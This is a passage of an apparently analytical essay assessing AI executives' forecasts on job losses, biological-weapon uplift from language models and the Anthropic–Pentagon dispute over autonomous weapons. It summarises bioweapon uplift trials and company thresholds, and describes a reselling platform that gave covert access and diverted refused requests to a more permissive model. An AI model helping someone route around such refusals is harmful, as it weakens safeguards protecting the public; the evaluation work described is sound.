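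In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, tried to count these missing hires. They projected the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and got 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. "The missing workers aren't being laid off," they wrote, in a passage that Irwin and Brown quote. "They're not being hired in the first place."

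The estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace. The researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Both fit the timing of the decline, which began in April 2023. ChatGPT was then less than five months old and few companies had reorganised work around it, whereas the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for a year. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the shortfall than of the beginning. Even if all 1.5 million people were looking for work, which they are not, the unemployment rate would be less than one percentage point higher, still far from 10 percent.

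RAISE US also has an interest in the answer. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), it exists to deal with job losses from AI, and its main partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation. That is a reason to look closely at its method, though the researchers' caution about the cause suggests they were not trying to promote a particular conclusion.

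Layoffs that companies blame on AI are easier to count but less informative. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction tied to data centres had added 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs are unlikely to go to people such as laid-off graphic designers.

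The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. An executive may tell investors that AI made staff unnecessary rather than admit to hiring too many people. A company may also keep quiet about AI to avoid a scandal. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, and said it was reducing bureaucracy. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired, and they seem to be the most affected.

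The data support a narrow version of Amodei's warning, that beginners are finding it harder to enter certain occupations and that AI is probably one of the reasons. They do not yet support the forecast about unemployment. Reaching 10 percent by May 2030 would take about 240,000 additional unemployed people every month from December 2026. Unemployment rose faster than that in the recession of 2007 to 2009, so the forecast is possible, but the present figures show no sign of such a rise. The data also end in June, so they cannot show what employers will do with models released in the autumn.

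### What governments could do for workers

Amodei published his June 2026 essay with an economic policy framework, in which Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. It recommends starting some now, with unemployment at about 5 percent, and others if the rate reaches about 10 percent or passes its historical peaks. The proposals differ considerably in how much they depend on the forecast.

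The case for collecting better data doesn't depend on the forecasts being right, because the data would help to test them. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies, a small government unit to track AI's spread through each sector, and a requirement that AI companies and other firms report how they use AI and what happens to their staff. California already has a public tracker, which Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues built with the state's employment department from unemployment insurance claims (*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, 2026). Padilla reported in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* that it initially showed no rise in claims from occupations exposed to AI. But people generally need a work history to claim, so the tracker will miss graduates who never got a first job. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced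 in November 2025 would partly address this gap by making large companies report the positions they leave unfilled because of AI, as well as the layoffs it causes.

The case for wage insurance requires only that some workers lose their jobs, for whatever reason. The United States has tried it for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, so somebody who went from $48,000 to $38,000 received $5,000 a year. The programme stopped taking new groups of workers in 2022. American evidence suggests that such a scheme can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less in benefits and pay more tax. Anthropic acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance would work badly if the forecast came true in full, because it only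 helps people who can find a lower-paid job. It also doesn't help new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

Retention incentives are multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move workers to substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. They, too, make sense at moderate levels of displacement. They can preserve jobs during a shock, but they can also prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. A company that gets a credit for keeping its current staff may hire even fewer beginners. Anthropic would gain more directly from these credits than from the other proposals, since the money would go to businesses that adopt AI, including its customers.

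A related proposal, which would make sense even if AI displaced nobody, would change how the tax code treats training. According to Anthropic's summary, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face restrictions on deducting the cost of training people. Sharfuddin would let companies deduct all job-related training immediately and would remove the $5,250 limit on tax-free help with education.

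Capital accounts give people investments instead of income. Congress has already created such accounts for children, although not because of AI. The tax law of July 2025 provides a federal deposit of $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to young adults and workers exposed to AI, and eventually to all adults of working age. The accounts can now hold only index funds, and Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies. It would also let people withdraw money for retraining or moving.

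At 7 percent annual growth, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 in 18 years. That would not help someone who loses a job in 2028, and Anthropic agrees that the accounts would not cushion displacement in the near term. It argues that they have to start early to be worth anything later. The accounts would spread the gains from AI more widely even if employment held up, so the case for them does not depend on the forecast of job losses. But if they held AI shares, millions of people would also have a reason to want AI companies to prosper, which might make those companies harder to regulate.

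Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, depends on the forecast more than any other measure does, and justifying it takes an even stronger forecast. A temporary rise in unemployment, even to 10 percent, calls for temporary benefits. Amodei would consider a basic income only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. The reason is the cost, since paying $1,000 a month to some 260 million adults would take about $3.1 trillion a year. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, and Axios wrote that it could raise trillions. To raise even $1 trillion a year at that rate, the companies would need annual revenue of $33 trillion, more than the output of the US economy in 2025.

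Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, thinks governments should concentrate on full employment instead of cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and argues that workers bargain better when employers compete for them. Anthropic's plan includes similar public investment, but only at the most severe level of disruption. Brookings describes other approaches that some states have begun to try, such as rules that keep a human involved in automated processes and a "right to retraining".

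In its framework, Anthropic also says it would support regulation to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided the regulation applied to every firm. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes this as conditional support for slowing AI development, but the framework refers to the rollout of AI and the pace at which firms displace workers. A government could slow both while laboratories kept building more capable models.

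The plan's main weakness is its use of the unemployment rate as the trigger. Anthropic chose the rate because people understand it and governments measure it regularly, and it also advises watching wages and labour force participation. But the unemployment rate is poor at detecting the harm for which there is most evidence. The policy that best fits the present data, payments for people who cannot find a first job after a documented search, would begin only at about 10 percent unemployment.

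### Whether the warning is an advertisement

A forecast that AI will replace half of all junior office staff is also a claim about what AI is worth. Employers who believe the forecast have a reason to buy AI before their competitors do, and investors can work out the value of the salaries it would replace. Amodei gave his 2025 interview the week after Anthropic released a new model, following a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. Suleyman's employer sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. When Amodei's essay appeared in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as a "marketing ploy".

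Amodei first answered critics who said he was hyping his product by saying they should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" This is a fair reason to examine the evidence, but it does not address his motive. He gives a better reply in the June essay, where he writes that he warned about job losses to give policymakers and companies the best chance to adapt, and that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". He also rejects the view, which he says is popular in the industry, that AI simply needs better marketing. He argues that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real.

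The warnings have been poor advertising in some respects. Staff who expect software to replace them have little reason to help their employer install it, and Amodei thinks economic anxiety causes much of the public hostility to data centres. He also says that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the people they have, which is easier to tell a customer than that half its junior staff will lose their jobs. Axios reported in 2025 that other AI executives had expressed the same fear in private. If they had mainly wanted to advertise, they would have said it in public, although conversations with journalists are never entirely private.

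McCrory's essay is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are marketing. If Anthropic mainly wanted to persuade buyers that Claude replaces workers, it would not have let its head of economics publish 18 months of research suggesting that, so far, Claude mostly does not. The research gives outsiders evidence to contradict the chief executive, even if, as a cynic could argue, the company gains from impressing investors with one message and calming politicians with the other.

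Suleyman's forecast is closer to a sales claim, because it predicts what software will be able to do by a certain date and he sells that software. Huang's scepticism does not disprove the warnings, because he has a commercial reason to deny them. Nvidia sells more chips if businesses adopt AI without fear of a political backlash. Amodei also has a commercial reason for issuing his warnings.

The measures Amodei asks for are a better guide to his motive than his forecast. Most of them would cost Anthropic little, because taxpayers would pay for wage insurance and retention credits, and statistical agencies would collect most of the data. Anthropic committed $200 million of its own in June 2026, but Fortune (2026) found few details of how it would spend the money. Anthropic would have to pay the token tax, however, and Amodei said in 2025 that it was "obviously" not in his economic interest.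 He named a rate at the time. A year later, the framework listed levies on AI use among several possible sources of revenue, without a rate, and Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the scenario in which they would be needed. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share, but campaigning for a particular tax on its own revenue would be much stronger evidence of that than another forecast.

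## Biological weapons: the forecasts and the experiments

On 25 July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could let many more people carry out a large biological attack. That period ended in July 2026. Few warnings from AI executives can be checked against both a date and experiments.

### What Amodei told the Senate

Before Amodei (2023) submitted *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that need specialist knowledge and cannot be found on Google or in a textbook. The models of 2023 supplied some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei wrote that if progress continued, there was "a substantial risk" that the models of 2025 or 2026 would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put guardrails in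 place.

The test of Amodei's forecast is how much a model without safeguards could have added to somebody's skills by mid-2026, not how many attacks have occurred. He predicted what AI would be able to do, and gave no probability more precise than "substantial". His forecast also applied only if guardrails were missing, and Anthropic and its main competitors have since added them.

Anthropic says it worries about biology in particular because a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first victims, and because advances in biotechnology may have lowered some of the material barriers that used to protect people.

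In his testimony, Amodei also asked for more than the transparency laws Anthropic later supported. He wrote that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, and he accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He now says the risks were too unclear for such rules at the time, but he recommended mandatory tests in July 2023.

### From quizzes to planning exercises

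Researchers cannot ethically test whether AI helps people build biological weapons by having them try, so they measure its effect indirectly. They compare models' test scores with experts' scores, ask people to plan an attack on paper with and without AI, or give novices harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

The best-known quiz is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere published in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent correctly. Models had evidently picked up some of the know-how that Amodei had said was missing from textbooks. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what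 to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

In January 2024, RAND, a policy research organisation, reported on an exercise in which 12 teams of three people played attackers planning biological attacks, for up to 80 hours each. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between teams with a chatbot and teams with only the internet. The same month, OpenAI published a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

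Results changed with the next generation of models. In a planning trial that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that AI made novices almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The studies' designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but a move from no clear effect to a large one in under two years is roughly what Amodei's extrapolation implied, at least for written plans.

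### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Carrying out a biological plan also takes manual skill, such as keeping cells alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with this work too. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

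From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and did not tell them which materials to choose. The staff who graded the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

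The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent and 12 percent.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was slightly wider and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

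So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean AI was a hindrance. Amodei reported a doubling or tripling from Anthropic's own measurements. The trial is compatible with a doubling in laboratory work but makes a tripling unlikely.

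Records of the participants' activity help explain the modest effect. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

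Some of these obstacles have probably shrunk. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before the end, and every model the participants used is now more than a year old. Better models correct faults such as errors in DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues point to newer systems, trained for biology, that make far fewer of these errors. Users have also had another year of practice. Better models will help less with poor manual skill. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

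In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the DNA, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. Someone working alone would have to obtain all the equipment and materials and combine the steps into one process.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, helped pay for the trial. Its members might welcome proof that their products are safe or, on the cynical view of the warnings, that those products are frighteningly powerful. Because the funders could have wanted either result, the advance registration and blind grading are better reasons to trust the trial than any guess about their motives.

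### How companies rate their own models

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after tests in which it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make known weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In a news report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said of someone trying to synthesise a virus like the one behind COVID that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The safeguards included filters on the model's output and better protection against its theft.

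Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic wrote that month of another model, Mythos 5.1, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it assumes that they do. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 had few new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that less expert users did not notice.

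The November finding on Claude Mythos 5.2 was similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding research plan. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but he objects that Anthropic never said what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

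Anthropic also reworded the higher threshold, CB-2, in 2026. It had applied to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In June 2026, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not reach CB-2, a judgement it called much less clear than for earlier models. Under the old wording, the same finding would seem to have put Mythos 5 over the threshold, so the change appears to have been more than a clarification in practice.

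The new wording may be better, since "significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good search engine. But a company can't offer much reassurance when it chooses the test, marks it and can change the pass mark.

Other companies reached similar judgements in 2025. In July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for the same kind of risk. Each company sets its own thresholds, so the ratings cannot be used to rank the models.

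Outsiders have checked only parts of this. SecureBio's quiz and the British planning study support the view that models contain a great deal of dangerous knowledge, and the Boston trial suggests that this knowledge helped novices much less with laboratory work. There is little independent testing on the higher threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, stressed how heavily Anthropic's conclusion depended on labour-intensive tests with human experts, and the newest automated test it could identify dated from May. Exercises with teams of specialists are much harder for an outside reviewer to repeat than automated tests.

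### Who tried to use Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published evidence of actual attempts at misuse, as opposed to tests of what people could do with a model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases from the company's own platform and withholds the countries, institutions and techniques involved. The company believes that no private firm had published such evidence before.

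In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a reselling platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. In another, a scientist spent weeks planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the scientist to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The last two cases involved toxins. The filters did not block the toxin work or the smallpox-related application because they are designed to keep known weapons away from novices and cannot determine a scientist's intentions.

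Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm, and it does not see the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

All five were working scientists, several with state support, and none resembles the disturbed loner in Amodei's January essay. This is partly because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and would never see a loner who used an open-weight model at home. Even so, the published evidence of real use is about skilled people working faster, whereas the 2023 forecast was mainly about more people being able to attempt an attack.

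### How the forecast fared

The Boston trial began almost exactly two years after the testimony, at the early end of the range Amodei had forecast. Even with the safety classifiers off, 73 of the 77 novices who used AI failed to complete a simplified, harmless version of the work. The models of summer 2025 did not fill in all the missing pieces for novices like these.

The far end of the range is harder to judge, because the 2026 models are much stronger and most of the evidence about them comes from the companies. Anthropic assumes that its models can significantly help people with basic training, but it has not shown that they can. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the risks to cybersecurity, which had already arrived, so he probably did not think his 2023 forecast had fully come true.

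He was right about the direction, and right that by 2025 developers would be unable to rule out the danger. He seems to have assumed too quickly that a model's knowledge gives its users the ability to act on it, and the specialists who expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed made the same mistake. The first condition for intervention is that the harm is likely or large enough, and the case here rests more on the size of the harm than on its likelihood. A 1.4-fold increase in a very small chance still leaves a very small chance, but the event could kill millions of people.

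### Testing, restricting or screening

A company that makes DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done so voluntarily since 2009. In 2024, the White House drew up a framework under which researchers with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Such a rule does not cover private customers, who are the ones to worry about. Screening could also be much better, since almost every supplier in the MIT study that Amodei cites filled a suspicious order.

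Screening DNA orders has the strongest case on present evidence because its value does not depend on the forecast. It would obstruct an attacker who learned from an open-weight model, a closed one or a university course. It also applies at the stage of obtaining DNA, which the Boston trial skipped because the organisers supplied it. AI does make screening harder. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening does little to stop a state laboratory that already has the pathogens.

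Mandatory testing of models has a different justification, which is that nobody outside the companies can say with confidence what the newest models add. Independent testers applying a fixed threshold would avoid the problem of a developer rewording its own. When Claude refused requests in the September cases, the operator of the reselling platform sent them to a competitor's more permissive model, so Anthropic's filters diverted some of the work without stopping it. Only a rule that covers every developer, such as mandatory testing, can change that, which supports the second condition, that private actors will not prevent the harm by themselves.

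Testing a model improves safety only if a bad result leads to action. The usual action is to make filters stricter, which can also block legitimate research. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) praises the model but warns readers that they will probably hit a guardrail if they do any real biology with it. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This works for an established laboratory but is less help to a student or a small company in a country Anthropic does not serve.

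Restricting open-weight models has the weakest support of the three measures, although the worry about copies that no developer can control is justified. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. This would barely reduce the danger because, as Amodei said in an Anthropic statement that month, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

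Testing before release makes more sense, because a developer can't correct a mistake in an open-weight model after releasing it. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. It trained one to be as dangerous in biology as it could, and concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" threshold. But a US rule would not bind a developer in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to agree. He thinks China might, since it has as much to fear from a plague as anyone.

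### Is the warning aimed at open-weight rivals?

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it loses a customer whenever a business runs a free model instead. In July 2026, the suspicion that it talks about bioweapons to eliminate this competition became a public dispute. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to matching the best American models, and the industry began to fear restrictions. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It gathered 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI signed, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026).

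Three days later, Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chips and on copying American models through their outputs.

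Amodei's 2023 testimony is consistent with this reply. He already listed open-source models among the ways bad actors might get around responsible developers, but only "if powerful enough open-source models become available", and he did not ask for a ban. Open-source models were then a minor commercial threat to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed the letter defending open weights, yet their own ratings show the same concern about biology. Anthropic therefore did not invent the concern to hurt its rivals, though it may still use it for that purpose.

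Holding all models to the same testing standard would burden developers of open-weight models more than developers of closed ones. The developer of a closed model that is dangerous without safeguards can point to those safeguards, but users can remove them from an open-weight model. The same standard would therefore block some open models while allowing their closed equivalents to be sold. Anthropic would gain from this, but the extra burden would also reflect a real difference in risk. Anthropic's commercial interest and the safety argument both support the proposal, so it is impossible to tell from the proposal alone which matters more to the company.

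The letter's signatories have money at stake too, since open models also need Nvidia's chips and the computers that Microsoft rents out. Their main safety argument is that many outside researchers can find and fix an open model's weaknesses. That is persuasive for software, where programmers can release a fix within days of finding a flaw. Amodei doubts that it applies to biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than an attack takes to spread. He has the stronger case on this point, although nobody has yet shown that an open-weight model enables an attacker to carry out such an attack.

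Amodei's critics have a stronger case when they separate his argument about biology from his argument about China. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells its models to the US government and defence customers, so its complaint is about powerful AI in "the wrong state's hands", which "is not a safety argument". Amodei's statement partly supports this, because he names authoritarian governments as his primary concern and biological and cyber attacks as his secondary one, and says that open weights are irrelevant to the first. The Next Web found another inconsistency. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company objected that other models already offered the same capability, which is much the same argument the letter makes for open weights.

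Amodei says that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He could be held to this if a competitor's open-weight model passed an independent biology test. If Anthropic then defended that model's release, at the cost of its own sales, the charge against it would be much weaker.

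## Autonomous weapons: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government that regulates AI to prevent a plague or mass unemployment is protecting the public from the companies' products, but with autonomous weapons the government is the customer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a national security risk.

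### The letters of 2015 and 2017

In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI researchers and others published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They predicted that weapons that choose and attack their own targets would be feasible "within years, not decades" and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for any significant military power to mass-produce. They wanted a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Musk, Hassabis and LeCun all signed, though LeCun dismisses many of today's other warnings. Most signatories did not sell weapons, but they admitted fearing that military uses would turn the public against AI as a whole.

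Two years later, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and Suleyman, wrote to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and asked the delegates to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter did not explicitly ask for a ban, although newspapers reported that it did.

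The 2015 forecast has proved fairly accurate. In Ukraine, both sides have used cheap drones that can finish an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A person has usually chosen the target first, so most of these drones are not fully autonomous.

Signing the letters did not commit anyone to turn down military work, so they are weak evidence of what their signatories would sacrifice. Google adopted principles in 2018 that ruled out building weapons, and in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new principles without that promise. Musk's xAI agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Grok models for any lawful purpose. Neither man has necessarily contradicted himself, since a person can want every country to give up a weapon and still oppose one country giving it up alone.

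### What the law requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles heading for a ship or base.

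The directive is the department's own policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 statute only requires the secretary to tell Congress about changes. The laws of war also forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. But no American statute forbids fully autonomous weapons as such, so a contract that permits "all lawful uses" permits them, provided that officials follow the directive.

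Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but that deadline will pass without one. The review conference of the existing weapons treaty ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with only a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and a group of seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate it within a year. But the treaty's 128 members must all agree, and Russia objected.

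Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that the talks will continue until 2028. Russia was one obstacle, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States. The willing states could write a treaty outside these talks, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

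### The two uses Anthropic refused

The most detailed public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

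In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

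Claude is a language model and does not fly drones, so the first prohibition probably matters most for systems that pick targets or coordinate many weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He objected to surveillance partly because the law was not written with AI in mind.

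Both restrictions relied on written terms alone. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, the company might have learned of it only from a leak.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are inconsistent, because the second implies that the military needs a product that the first treats as too dangerous to use. On 26 February, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

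### The penalties

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a manufacturer of army boots from using Claude to answer customers' questions. In early March the Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws. No earlier administration had applied such a label to an American company.

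The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown because the company wanted a say in operational decisions and had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the penalties, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

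Michael's conduct is hard to reconcile with the memorandum. On 4 March, two days after the date on the memorandum, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin inferred that the government did not really fear sabotage.

### Opposite rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin suspended the penalties challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

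The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different statutes. The law Lin considered covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which poorly describes a supplier that openly states its terms. The law the appeals court considered covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

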